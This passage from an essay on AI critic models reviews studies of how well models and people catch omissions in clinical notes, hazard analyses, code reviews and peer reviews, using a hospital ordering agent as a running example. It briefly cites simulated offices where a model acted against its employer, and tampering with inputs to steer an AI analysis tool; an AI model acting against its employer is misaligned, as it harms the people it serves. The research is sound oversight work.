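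Both methods usually missed an omission when the note restated the fact elsewhere. The four-step system flagged none of those 57 notes and the single prompt flagged four. The surviving mention was nearly always under a different heading, where a doctor in a hurry might not look, so the note was arguably still deficient even though it contained the fact. The hospital's plan could have the same fault if an appendix mentioned that suppliers ration scarce drugs but the list of risks did not. A critic that checks only whether the plan mentions rationing would miss this.

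### Whether the test favours the method

The test may be circular. Its omissions are facts that a model extracted from the transcript, and the four-step system starts by having the same model extract facts from the transcript. The system could therefore look good because it and the test rely on the same model's judgment of what belongs in a note.

Fox and colleagues offer three main pieces of evidence against this. A cruder checking method, which used its own prompts and a different model to extract the facts, scored 0.801 on the same pairs. The extraction process recovered 646 of 650 facts that people had written down for scripted consultations. Finally, a physician reviewed ten notes on which the four-step system and the best ordinary judge disagreed. Without knowing which had given which verdict, the physician sided with the four-step system every time.

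The first piece of evidence makes it unlikely that the result depends on particular prompts or on a shared model, but the cruder method also lists facts, so the evidence can't rule out that the test favours listing in general. The second is stronger because the facts came from people, although the researchers wrote those consultations themselves and counted only the extractions that passed their audit. The third is weak because the physician, Fox, had designed the study. No independent clinician has confirmed that the planted omissions are documentation failures, and the researchers call this their main unresolved question.

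The researchers also have a commercial interest in the answer, and they designed the four-step system. In their favour, they published the test pairs, prompts and judgements, and reported that their company's existing judge scored 0.518 on omissions, close to guessing.

### How physicians compare

Fox and colleagues did not test human reviewers, but they cite a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught roughly a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. If that result holds more widely, these judges' difficulty with omissions is not common to all reviewers.

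The physicians' catch rates look similar to those of the two automated methods, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. The physicians also worked without a source document. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, clinicians who had the source document found about half of the omissions. An overseer who relies on physicians alone should still expect many omissions to be missed.

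### Where the list comes from when there is no transcript

The safety officer has no transcript that shows everything that could go wrong with the ordering agent, so the list of checks has to come from another source, such as general knowledge of how similar systems tend to fail.

*Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* (2026) shows how much such a list can help. A backtest is a trial of an investment strategy on past data, and the experimenters planted 48 flaws of eight kinds. When asked an open question, a model found 39 of them in written descriptions and 35 in code. When the prompt named the eight kinds of flaw, it found all 48 in both. The list helped most when the flaw was preparing the data with information from the whole period, including what a trader could not yet have known. The model found that flaw once in 12 attempts with the open question, but every time with the list.

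But these flaws are in the material, and the list named exactly the kinds of flaw the experimenters had planted. The officer has no such list, and a list that covered only malfunctions would lead the critic to repeat the officer's mistake.

Engineers have methods for generating a broader list. One is HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, which *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) dates to the 1970s. A team takes each important quantity in a process, such as pressure or flow, and combines it with guide words such as "no", "more" and "less". For each combination, the team asks what could cause that deviation and what would follow. Applied to the agent's orders, the guide words might produce this:

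| Guide word | Deviation | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No | The agent places no order | A ward runs out |
| Less | The order is too small | Patients miss doses |
| More | The order is too large | Drugs expire on the shelf |
| Other than | The order has the wrong unit | Boxes arrive instead of pens |
| Early | The agent orders at the first rumour of a shortage | Hoarding drains the supply chain |

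The table includes three risks that the officer had missed: the order that is too small, the wrong unit and hoarding. But I chose the entries knowing about those risks. Another team might write "stock arrives sooner than needed" beside "early" and move on. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* warns that the method's success depends greatly on the analysts, and that the number of combinations can grow very large.

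System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) suits the hospital's problem better in one respect. As *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) explains, it grew out of the idea that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems come from unsafe interactions between parts that are working as designed, as happens with hoarding. The analyst lists the losses to avoid, the hazards that could lead to them and the actions that control the system. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) gives four checks for each action: whether it could cause a hazard by not happening, by happening, by coming at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or by lasting for the wrong length of time.

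To answer the second question, the officer considers what happens when the agent orders exactly as intended. Whether the officer identifies hoarding as a hazard depends on the losses listed at the start of the analysis. If the list covers only harm to the hospital's own patients, buying early in a shortage looks prudent. It becomes a hazard once the list includes other hospitals running out, or the supplier cutting the hospital off.

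An analysis can therefore fill in every box and still be incomplete. If the agent can take five actions, the four questions give 20 boxes. A language model will readily write something in each, but a full grid doesn't measure the model's recall. The grid also omits anything outside the system boundary the analyst drew. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to an AI hazard-analysis tool and finds risks that the usual analysis would miss, such as someone tampering with the system description to steer the results. The hospital faces a similar risk if the vendor writes the description that the critic reads.

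Checking items separately can also miss dangers that exist only in combination. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (Iqbal, 2026) gave five older models readings from safety sensors. The models were nearly perfect when one sensor exceeded its limit, but they gave no precautionary warning when several readings were high and each was below its own limit. A hospital using a checklist could likewise approve the agent's speed, its access to supplier notices and its lack of an order limit, and miss that the three together make hoarding likely.

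### Language models in hazard analysis

Proposals to use language models for this work are fairly recent. *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023) suggested that analysts question a model about a system while keeping responsibility for the result. Its sample questions, such as whether a given condition could contribute to a given hazard, mostly ask the model to judge something the analyst has already thought of.

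In later work, the model does more of the listing. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) used a six-item checklist based on STPA and found language models "effective in systematically exploring different problems". This finding is encouraging, but it is the researchers' own assessment of a worked example. Estimating recall would require a separate list of hazards that experts compiled before seeing the model's output.

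Comparing a model's document with an expert's can also mislead if it only measures how similar the texts are. In *Trust at Your Own Peril*, Topcu, Husain and colleagues (2025) had language models write parts of an engineering document that an expert had already written. When the models were prompted carefully, software that measures similarity of meaning could not distinguish their versions from the expert's. But a close reading found serious faults in the models' versions, including numerical estimates with no basis and requirements fixed too early. The models are now old, but the same measurement problem still applies to lists of risks, because two lists can sound alike even when only one includes the risk that matters.

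Radiotherapy departments are a good place to look for better evidence because they already use failure mode and effects analysis, in which experts list the ways each step of a process could fail. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026), specialists used four models to look for failures that could supplement an expert analysis of a treatment-planning system. This design addresses the officer's question of what a model adds to the experts' work. But a count of new failures would not give marginal recall, because nobody knows how many failures the experts missed in total.

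Another approach is to reuse other people's lists. *An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy* describes a prototype that combines failures from several published analyses in one database and adds an AI assistant. Radiotherapy professionals found it usable, but the developers have not yet tested whether it improves risk analysis. If another hospital had recorded hoarding in a shared database like this, the critic could find it by comparison.

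Borrowed lists can also supply missing options. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (Gutfraind and Bier, 2025) describes a team that was trying to reduce false statements by an AI system. The team went through a catalogue of more than 100 general strategies for managing risk and judged 15% of them highly promising and new to the project. This is one team's judgement about one project, but it suggests that even specialists can gain from a list made for other fields. Gutfraind and Bier also had a language model match the strategies to projects, and found most of its raw suggestions infeasible or too complex, though some were interesting.

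Later checks can't restore what a list lacks, whoever makes it. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) gives an example from a system that reconstructs cyberattacks from computer logs. A search returned only the ten highest-ranked items of each type, so it silently dropped the eleventh of the attackers' server addresses. In another case, two models' recall rose to 96% when the researchers asked for a list of every step of the attack instead of a narrative, which helped because the logs contained those steps.

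Lists can also be too vague to catch the omission. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) examines grading criteria written by language models. In one task it analysed, 24 of the 30 criteria that the models still missed required a number. A hospital checklist with the item "limits on order size" would pass a plan that mentions limits without giving the number or the unit.

### Premortem prompts for models

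A model can start by imagining failure, as people do in a premortem, instead of working through guide words. *InvThink* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) had models list the harms that could follow from a request, analyse their consequences and then answer in a way that avoids them. The paper tested this both as a prompt and as a training method.

The models did behave more safely. On harmful requests about finance, law and medicine, the prompt alone lowered the average harmfulness of one model's answers from 3.12 to 2.02 on a five-point scale. An ordinary safety instruction lowered it to 2.39. With training, it fell to 1.22, compared with 1.62 for similar training without the lists of harms. In simulated offices where a model had an incentive to act against its employer, the prompt reduced harmful actions from 7% of trials to 2%.

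All of these scores measure the final answer or action, not how many of the relevant harms the model listed. The training reward also depended only on the final answer. The lists in the training examples averaged 2.4 harms per request, which may be enough for deciding how to answer, since one serious harm can be enough reason to refuse. The officer, who has missed 18 risks, needs a much longer list. To test whether a premortem prompt would help, one could give a critic plans with known omissions, with and without the prompt, and compare how many omissions it names and how many false ones it adds.

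## Critic models as assistants to human reviewers

If a critic raises the issue of hoarding, the hospital's plan improves only if the safety officer takes the point seriously and changes the plan. Premise 4 is that overseers can recognise a critic's valid points and use them, so an experiment testing it has to examine the overseer's final work as well as the critique. OpenAI published two influential experiments of this kind, in 2022 and 2024. Software companies have since put AI reviewers into daily use, which provides a different sort of evidence.

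### Help with criticising summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to criticise summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. In one example, the summary describes a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that it should have mentioned that the setting is a video game. This omission is source-bound, since anyone can confirm it by reading the story.

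In the main experiment, paid reviewers wrote as many different criticisms of a summary as they could. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model and could adopt any of them with a click. The summaries came from the model, from people doing their best, and from people who deliberately included a flaw that was hard to detect.

Reviewers with a critic model's help produced about 50% more criticisms, but they might have accepted bad suggestions. The deliberately misleading summaries are a better test because their writers had recorded what was wrong with them. Reviewers found the intended flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without, each with a standard error of 5 points. The writers judged about the same share of the reviewers' criticisms valid in both cases (71% with help, 73% without), and the number of valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96 with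 help.

The first result implies a rough marginal recall of about a quarter. Reviewers working alone missed the intended flaw in 73% of cases, and help from the critic reduced that by 18 points, to 55%.

The results for omissions look encouraging. Most of the model's critiques pointed out missing content, and help from the model increased reviewers' criticisms of that kind the most. The judges of clinical notes in the last section were much worse at catching omissions than added or altered statements, even though they also had the source text. One possible reason is that Saunders and colleagues made their critic criticize every summary, even a perfect one. A short summary always leaves something out, so "it should mention X" is an easy criticism to make. Minor criticisms also increased the most, though reviewers with help found more major and critical flaws too.

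It can be hard to tell whether such a point is valid. One summary said only that a story was about a world with an eighth day. A human rater accepted the critique that the summary "could mention the Transitioners", who appear in the story, but rejected one saying that it "should mention" them. The rater may have rejected that critique because it was a repeat, or because they thought the detail was optional.

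The experiment is less informative about considerations that would not have occurred to any reviewer. The critic learned by imitating criticisms from the same pool of reviewers it later helped, and Saunders and colleagues thought it unlikely to write a critique that no reviewer would have written. Reviewers made 0.24 valid and novel criticisms per misleading summary with its help and 0.18 without, a difference well within the margin of error. A critic like this can make up for haste or lapses of attention, but it would be less useful to an officer whose whole profession tends to overlook supply chains.

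### Detecting a flaw and stating it

Saunders and colleagues also asked whether a model could recognise a poor summary but fail to explain what was wrong with it. They had the model write two summaries, then chose between them either by the model's yes-or-no judgement of whether each had a flaw or by a critique of each, which a person rated for severity. If the critiques had conveyed everything the model detected, choosing by critique should have worked at least as well as choosing by the model's judgement.

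Choosing by critique worked less well than the yes-or-no judgement, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. Saunders and colleagues concluded that models may have relevant knowledge that they "cannot or do not articulate as critiques". A critic might therefore rate the hospital's plan as poor and still fail to tell the officer why. But the yes-or-no judgement may have relied partly on clues that would make a poor critique, such as a careless writer's style. On addition and reading-comprehension questions, however, choosing by critique worked better.

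*FindTheFlaws* tests models on errors that experts have checked. Recchia and colleagues collected solutions to difficult problems in fields including medicine, science, law and programming. For the science questions, they asked experts to make the flaws subtle enough to fool a non-expert who could search the internet. A model had to classify each solution as flawed or not and identify any error.

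On the medical questions, the best model had an F1 of 94% at separating correct answers from flawed ones, and named the expert's error in 80% of the flawed answers. A clinician working alone scored 55% and 34% on the same two measures. On the science questions, Recchia and colleagues found that GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at recognising flawed solutions but worse at naming the error. The hardest cases were arguments about computer programs that reached the right verdict for a wrong reason. The best model identified the problem in 40% of these cases, and human experts did so in 26%.

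The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones probably do better. The results still matter for completeness because all of these errors were in the text the models read. If a model can recognise that a solution is flawed but miss an error in the text, a low rating for the hospital's plan is a reason to keep looking for problems, even when the critic's specific complaints are trivial.

### Hidden bugs in computer code

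In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) moved from summaries to computer code. They trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to review programs written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the programs and described each one. To make the bugs harder to find, the researchers also asked the contractors to confirm that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts.

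CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the humans spent a median of about 50 minutes on each task. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the humans' shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. On mistakes that ChatGPT made on its own, raters who did not know the source of each critique preferred CriticGPT's to a human's 63% of the time.

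The raters also scored each critique for comprehensiveness, on a scale from 1 to 7, based on whether it missed any clear and severe problems. This score is a limited measure of recall, because raters can only mark a critique down for missing a problem they know about. They had a description of one known bug for each program, and nobody had a full list of the others. The raters also agreed with each other less about comprehensiveness than about whether a critique mentioned the known bug.

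People with CriticGPT's help wrote more comprehensive critiques than people without it. They started from a form prefilled with CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to. They often deleted comments but rarely added any. Their critiques contained fewer invented problems and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own, but were no more comprehensive.

In this arrangement, the people mainly filtered the critic's output, which can raise precision but not recall. If the officer only filters the critic's draft, the final list will omit any risk the critic missed, even one the officer would have thought of alone.

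A further experiment tested more directly whether a critic can find problems that an overseer has missed. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that one person had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of those cases, the reviewer agreed that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of answers that the first had called flawless. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem. But they suggest that a critic can draw attention to faults that a second human reviewer would usually miss.

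The critic did not significantly help contractors judge solutions to difficult competition problems. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs was correct and could not run either. McAleese and colleagues had sampled many programs to find correct solutions to problems this hard, while the critic had only one attempt at each critique, and they suspect that this imbalance explains the result. An officer who asks for a single quick critique of a plan that took weeks to develop may face the same problem.

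These experiments also give some reason to doubt that models always detect more than they state. McAleese and colleagues trained separate models to judge whether a program contained an inserted bug. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. Writing a critique can evidently uncover problems that a yes-or-no judgement misses.

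### Comments tied to a quotation

CriticGPT attaches each comment to a quoted piece of the program. This helps a reviewer check the comment, but it could make some omissions harder to point out.

A critic can tie some omissions to a specific passage in the text. One program in the paper encrypts a message and throws away the authentication tag, a code that would reveal tampering. CriticGPT quoted the encryption function and pointed out that the program never checks the tag. Similarly, a critic of the hospital's plan could quote the line that limits orders to 15 and add that it gives no unit.

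If the plan mentions that the agent reads supplier notices, a critic can attach a warning about hoarding there. Otherwise, the critic would have to pick an unrelated sentence or write a general comment.

CriticGPT's search method discourages general comments. It forces the model to begin a quotation, tries four continuations, keeps the best two according to a model that predicts human ratings, and repeats this for four rounds. Between rounds, it deletes the last paragraph of a partial critique if that paragraph contains no quotation. When it chooses among the 28 candidates at the end, it also adds a bonus for each quoted passage. A remark about something absent from the whole program therefore gets no bonus, and the search may delete it between rounds.

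McAleese and colleagues did not score omissions separately, so the size of this effect is unknown. They acknowledge that real bugs can be spread across many lines and hard to locate, and that they did not study such cases. For a plan, a sensible precaution would be to give the critic a separate section for points that don't belong to any sentence. Comments there could name the goal that the omission threatens, such as keeping every ward supplied.

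### What a long list costs

Changing the bonus for quoted passages makes CriticGPT's critiques longer or shorter. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques were more likely to mention the known bug, but also more likely to include invented problems and trivial complaints. They could not say which balance between the two was best.

For the officer, that depends on how much work it takes to check each point. Suppose one critic makes 40 points, of which 10 are valid, and another makes 10 points, of which 6 are valid.

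| | Long list | Short list |
|---|---|---|
| Points to check | 40 | 10 |
| Valid points | 10 | 6 |
| Invalid points | 30 | 4 |
| Checks per valid point | 4 | 1.7 |

The long list has four more valid points but requires 30 more checks, or 7.5 for each extra valid point. At ten minutes per check, the officer would spend five more hours finding those four points. That time is well spent if one of them is hoarding, but not if all four concern the dashboard.

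The long list is also better only if the officer finishes it. An officer who has time for 20 checks and takes the points in random order will find about five valid points in the long list and all six in the short one. The critic can solve much of this problem by putting its most promising points first. The officer can then work down the long list and stop when the remaining points no longer seem worth checking.

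Extra suggestions added little to reviewing time in Saunders and colleagues' experiments. In an early version, reviewers found 0.74 flaws per summary without help, 1.06 when they saw four critiques and 1.31 when they saw eight, and they took about six minutes in every condition. But they were checking claims against a fairly short passage, which is much quicker than investigating how a supplier might behave in a shortage.

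Code review is often closer to the officer's situation. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about OpenAI's code reviewer, Trębacz describes dismissing some of its comments at first and realising only after an hour's investigation that they were right. Someone in more of a hurry would have rejected a valid point. Long lists of comments make this mistake more likely, because a reader who has just dismissed several false alarms has less reason to spend an hour on the next comment.

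In a written account with the same title, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give a formula for the value of a comment. Let p be the chance that the comment is correct, S the cost it saves if so, V the cost of checking it and F the damage that a false alarm does. Then

value = p·S − V − (1 − p)·F

The comment is worth making when this is positive, which means that

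p > (V + F) / (S + F)

Suppose V and F are both 1. If a minor problem would do 9 units of harm, the critic should mention it only if the chance of being right is above 2/10, or 20%. If hoarding would do 199 units of harm, the threshold falls to 2/200, or 1%. A critic that drops every point below a fixed level of confidence will therefore leave out some of the warnings that the officer most needs. Setting the threshold according to the potential harm would be better, although the critic would then have to estimate that harm.

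### AI code review in daily use

OpenAI favoured precision in the reviewer it gives to programmers. Trębacz and colleagues say they accepted "modestly reduced recall" because people stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. This makes sense for a product, since programmers won't learn of missing considerations from comments they don't read. But it also means the critic leaves out some points it could have raised.

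OpenAI has the opposite priority during training, when one AI system checks another's code, and accepts more false alarms to catch more mistakes. An officer mainly worried about completeness may want a setting closer to that one. According to Trębacz and colleagues, users can adjust this through their instructions, from reporting only the most certain and critical problems to sharing as many findings as possible.

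A better critic can sometimes avoid the trade-off. GPT-5 found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole codebase and run programs than when it saw only the proposed change. Similarly, the hospital could give the critic its purchasing records and supplier contracts along with the plan. The critic could then find some open-ended omissions, such as a rationing clause that the plan ignores, by comparing the plan directly with those documents.

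Reports from companies mostly describe what programmers do with the comments:

- At OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments.
- At the appliance maker Beko, people resolved 73.8% of automated comments, according to *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026).
- AutoCommenter, which checks code against Google's written guidelines, had an estimated resolution rate of about 40%, according to *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026).

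These percentages are not directly comparable. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* points out that applying a suggested edit, closing a discussion and repairing the underlying problem are different outcomes. A programmer may change a line just to satisfy the reviewer, or ignore a valid warning because the deadline is near. At best, the figures roughly indicate precision, and they don't measure how many problems the reviewer missed.

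Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a more expensive system in which several agents search for bugs in parallel, check each other's findings and rank them by severity. After Anthropic introduced it internally, the share of proposed code changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect.

That is a very low rejection rate, though an engineer who ignores a finding may not mark it. The rise to 54% also doesn't show how many of the other changes contained bugs that nobody mentioned. Time and cost may limit the use of such thorough searches. InfoQ (2026) reported that some commenters doubted whether 20 minutes and $15–25 per review would be practical for teams with many changes.

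Anthropic also gives two examples of problems that people had missed or might well have missed. In the first, a one-line change looked routine but would have broken a service's authentication, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have noticed. In the second, the system found that code next to the part under review had a bug that repeatedly erased stored encryption keys. This shows that a critic can find problems outside the submitted change. Both examples come from a product announcement, though, and a company naturally picks its best cases for one.

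OpenAI tested recall on a set of known problems. Its AI reviewer found a large share of the severe ones even with a small computing budget, and did better on code written by people than on code written by AI. But the known problems were ones that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The set included nothing the earlier reviewer had missed, so a new critic that missed the same problems could score 100%.

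Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer accepted changes now need a bug fix afterwards. This finding is more relevant because it reflects what happened to the code. But they give no figure, and other parts of OpenAI's process may have changed over the same period.

### When the critic's list ends the search

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled experiment that compared code review with and without a critic. The researchers recruited 29 programmers, nearly all working professionals, and inserted 48 problems into 12 short programs. The programmers reviewed some programs alone and others starting from a review by ChatGPT. For a third group of programs, they received a review that covered every inserted problem, which the researchers had written themselves but presented as automatic.

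The programmers kept 89% of the problems that ChatGPT listed. Its help increased the number of minor problems they found, but not the number of severe ones. They also saved no time, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code. Even the review that covered every inserted problem saved no time, so a more accurate critic will not necessarily speed up the overseer's work.

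The most important result for completeness is that programmers who started from a review mostly stayed with the locations it mentioned and searched little elsewhere, while those who worked alone commented on widely varying parts of the programs. The experiment was small and used a 2024 version of ChatGPT with a one-sentence prompt, so a current critic might well find more severe problems. But the programmers' attention also narrowed with the review that covered every inserted problem, which suggests that better critics won't automatically prevent this.

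Saunders and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Their reviewers made about 1.5 times as many criticisms with help as without. They took about as many from the model as unaided reviewers wrote, so they must have written only about half as many themselves. Some of this drop is harmless, because reviewers don't need to write a criticism that the model has already supplied. It becomes a problem when they also stop looking for points that the model missed.

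A critic can help each overseer find more risks while causing the group to find fewer. Suppose the hospital's plan has 30 risks and two officers review it. If they work independently and each finds 12 at random, together they find about 19 on average. If both start from the same critic's list of 12 valid risks, accept all of them, and each add only three from the remaining 18, each officer has 15 risks, but together they have at most 18.

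| | Working alone | Starting from the critic's list |
|---|---|---|
| Risks found by each officer | 12 | 15 |
| Average number found by both | 4.8 | 12.5 |
| Combined list | 19.2 | 17.5 |
| Capture–recapture estimate of the total | 30 | 18 |

With the critic, each officer finds three more risks, but their combined list is shorter. It also looks almost complete, because the officers agree on nearly everything. The estimated number of missing risks is 0.5, but the true number is 12.5. These numbers are invented, and a good enough critic would make the combined list longer too.

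*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) raises a similar concern about peer review, warning that reviewers who receive AI suggestions may defer to them and that their opinions may converge. It calls for user studies to test whether this happens. A feasibility study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) suggests that a detailed AI critique can cover a lot of evidence but also influence which issues its human supervisors notice.

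A critic that lists no problems can be as misleading as one that lists many, since it may have searched badly. Trębacz says some people at OpenAI have begun to assume that code is safe to release once the AI reviewer approves it. OpenAI tracks how often problems get through review, and Trębacz says this is not yet a prominent issue.

### Asking a model to disagree

A second model that argues against the first might reduce over-reliance. Chiang and colleagues tested this in a 2024 experiment on groups that made decisions with advice from an AI system. They added a devil's advocate, powered by a language model, that challenged either the system's recommendation or the majority's opinion. They found some evidence that challenging the recommendation helped groups rely on the system more appropriately.

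This is useful if the officer tends to accept whatever the first critic says. But the experiment was about when to trust a recommendation, and a group can learn to distrust bad advice without finding any new risks. To test for completeness, researchers could give groups a plan with known omissions and count how many they find with and without the model. They would also need a group that gets extra discussion time instead of a devil's advocate, because any gain might come from the longer discussion.

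### Making a list before seeing the critic's

A simpler precaution is for the overseer to finish an independent review first. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a planned randomised study of this approach with 50 students. Each student will submit a review that they can't change afterwards. Half the students will then receive AI feedback, while the other half continue alone for the same length of time. The researchers plan to measure whether feedback helps students detect major problems, and whether it leads them to add false ones or change sound judgements.

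Giving both groups equal time matters because students can find omissions on a second look even without a critic. Bond and colleagues found that simply warning people that some of their objectives are missing can help them identify more. If the students who continue alone find nearly as many new problems as those with AI feedback, most of the apparent benefit of the feedback comes from looking again.

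People may not choose this order unless someone requires it. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar tried a tool that showed an AI review at the start and another that answered questions on request. They generally preferred the review at the start, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. That format gives reviewers the critic's list before they have made their own.

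The safety officer could write and save a list of the 12 risks before opening the critic's list. The saved list would include any of those risks that the critic had missed, and the officer could see which of the critic's points were new.

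## What AI and human reviewers of the same paper each find

An officer who saves their own list before opening the critic's can compare the two, but only for one plan. Scientific peer review allows the same comparison on a much larger scale, because people and AI models can review the same manuscript separately and researchers can then match their points. Reviewers raise both errors of commission, such as a wrong equation, and omissions, such as a missing control experiment or alternative explanation. Most studies count the two together.

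### Eighty-two papers reviewed by people and by models

The most detailed comparison comes from Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They chose 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals for which they could get the published reviews and the pre-review manuscript. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro reviewed the manuscripts, with access to the supplementary files, the papers' code and a restricted web search. Then 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating whether each of 2,960 criticisms from the human and AI reviewers was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence.

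The best human reviewer of each paper was correct more often than the models (92% of points, against 82% to 86%). But when the models were correct, their points tended to be more significant. For GPT-5.2, 60% of points passed all three tests, compared with 48% for the best human reviewer and 36% for the weakest. The models' advantage in significance is less certain, because two scientists rating the same point agreed on its significance only 60% of the time.

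Those figures describe precision, but the overlap between reviewers' points matters more for completeness. One AI reviewer raised 27.1% of a given human reviewer's points, and another human reviewer raised 25.8%. The AI was therefore about as likely as a second human to raise a point the first had made, though both left out most of them.

In the other direction, about 26% of the AI reviewers' points (95% confidence interval 16% to 35%) appeared in none of the human reviews, of which the study used up to three per paper. The scientists rated 82% of these new points correct, almost the same share as for the AI points that people had also raised, though a slightly smaller share were highly significant. 48% of the new points passed all three tests. AI reviews averaged 4.2 points, so about one point per review was new, and roughly every second review added a new point that passed all three tests,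 a modest gain over what the expert reviewers had already found.

Kim and colleagues counted two points as the same only if they made the same criticism of the same part of the paper. If one reviewer says a figure lacks error bars and another dislikes its colours, they have the same target but different criticisms. Together, the three models commented on the targets of 83% of the human points, but made the same criticism in only 46% of cases. Similarly, the safety officer could get several comments on the paragraph about supplier notices, all about how often the agent reads them and none about hoarding.

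### How the number of points affects the comparison

The models in this study could make at most five points per paper, while human reviews contained 8.8 on average. So the models matched a human colleague's coverage with about half as many points, and they would probably have covered more without the limit. When Kim and colleagues later raised GPT-5.4's limit from 5 to 15, it made 7.4 points per paper, up from 3.6, and covered 42% of the best-rated human points, up from 27%. Its precision stayed at about 95%, according to an AI judge.

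That seems to conflict with the comparison by Fichtl and colleagues, in which controlling for the number of points largely eliminated GPT-5's lead over human reviewers. The two studies used different models and papers, but their methods may explain part of the difference. The adjustment by Fichtl and colleagues amounts to picking points at random from a long review, whereas a model limited to five points will presumably choose the ones it rates most important.

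Models and people are also most likely to agree on the important points. GPT-5 covered 46% of the human criticisms that Fichtl and colleagues classed as essential, 34% of the recommended ones and 12% of the minor ones. An officer with little time should therefore ask for a short list instead of reading part of a long one.

None of these percentages will apply directly to a hospital's plan. When Fichtl and colleagues moved from papers at a machine-learning conference to papers in Nature Communications, GPT-5's coverage of the human criticisms fell from 52% to 33%, and a human reviewer's fell from 27% to 14%. A hospital would need to measure how much reviewers agree on its own plans.

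### When judges prefer the AI review

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) reports a much more favourable result for AI. The study used 134 human reviews of 124 draft papers from a Harvard service that pays outside experts to write long, constructive reviews. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same drafts, once with the human reviewers' instructions and once with a specially written prompt and web search. GPT-5.5 then compared the human and AI reviews of each paper.

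The AI review ranked higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, both overall and in every area that King and Worthington examined. It also made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. Both an AI judge and human judges preferred the AI reviews. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that three former journal editors chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements, without knowing that one review in each pair came from an AI model. The AI reviews kept their lead in comparisons limited to reviews of similar length.

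This is strong evidence that an author would find the AI review useful, but weaker evidence that the review is complete, because a judge can prefer one review without knowing what both missed. The seven areas in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) are theory, methods, weaknesses, framing, communication, figures and sources. A review could win in all seven by discussing fewer problems more clearly. The judge also based the overall ranking on the two reviews alone, although the AI review still won at least 132 of the 134 pairs when the judge could read the manuscript.

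AI judges can overrate how much a review covers. Fichtl and colleagues had GPT-5 rate reviews out of five for how well they covered the paper. It gave its own reviews of the conference papers an average of 5.0 and the human reviews 3.2, even though its own contained only about half of the criticisms that people had made. King and Worthington avoided having a model judge its own reviews by using models from two companies, but models from different companies can also overlook the same problem.

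Critics of the Harvard study have raised related doubts. *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) notes that an AI model generated the dimensions on which the judge compared the reviews, and that the human judges may not have been experts in the papers' subjects. *Is AI review better than human review?* (Li, 2026) argues that editors who have not read a paper closely can't evaluate the scientific depth of a review. These objections are stronger for omissions, since noticing an omission often takes close knowledge of the subject.

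King and Worthington also cite contrary evidence from a study of 119 articles in BMJ Open, in which Rajakumar and colleagues found that human reviewers raised more detailed and varied substantive points than ChatGPT did. The range of points raised is a better measure of completeness than a judge's preference, so this result deserves weight, though it may partly reflect the model used. In another study that King and Worthington cite, two editors of a cardiology journal rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts above human ones on five of seven criteria. These findings are compatible because a review can be clearer and more accurate than another and still cover a narrower range of problems.

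A much larger trial had similarly mixed results. The AAAI-26 conference gave every paper sent for full review one AI review alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that a follow-up survey drew 5,834 responses, and that people preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. They complained that the AI reviews were too long and that the AI had difficulty telling important issues from minor ones.

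### Where each kind of reviewer looks

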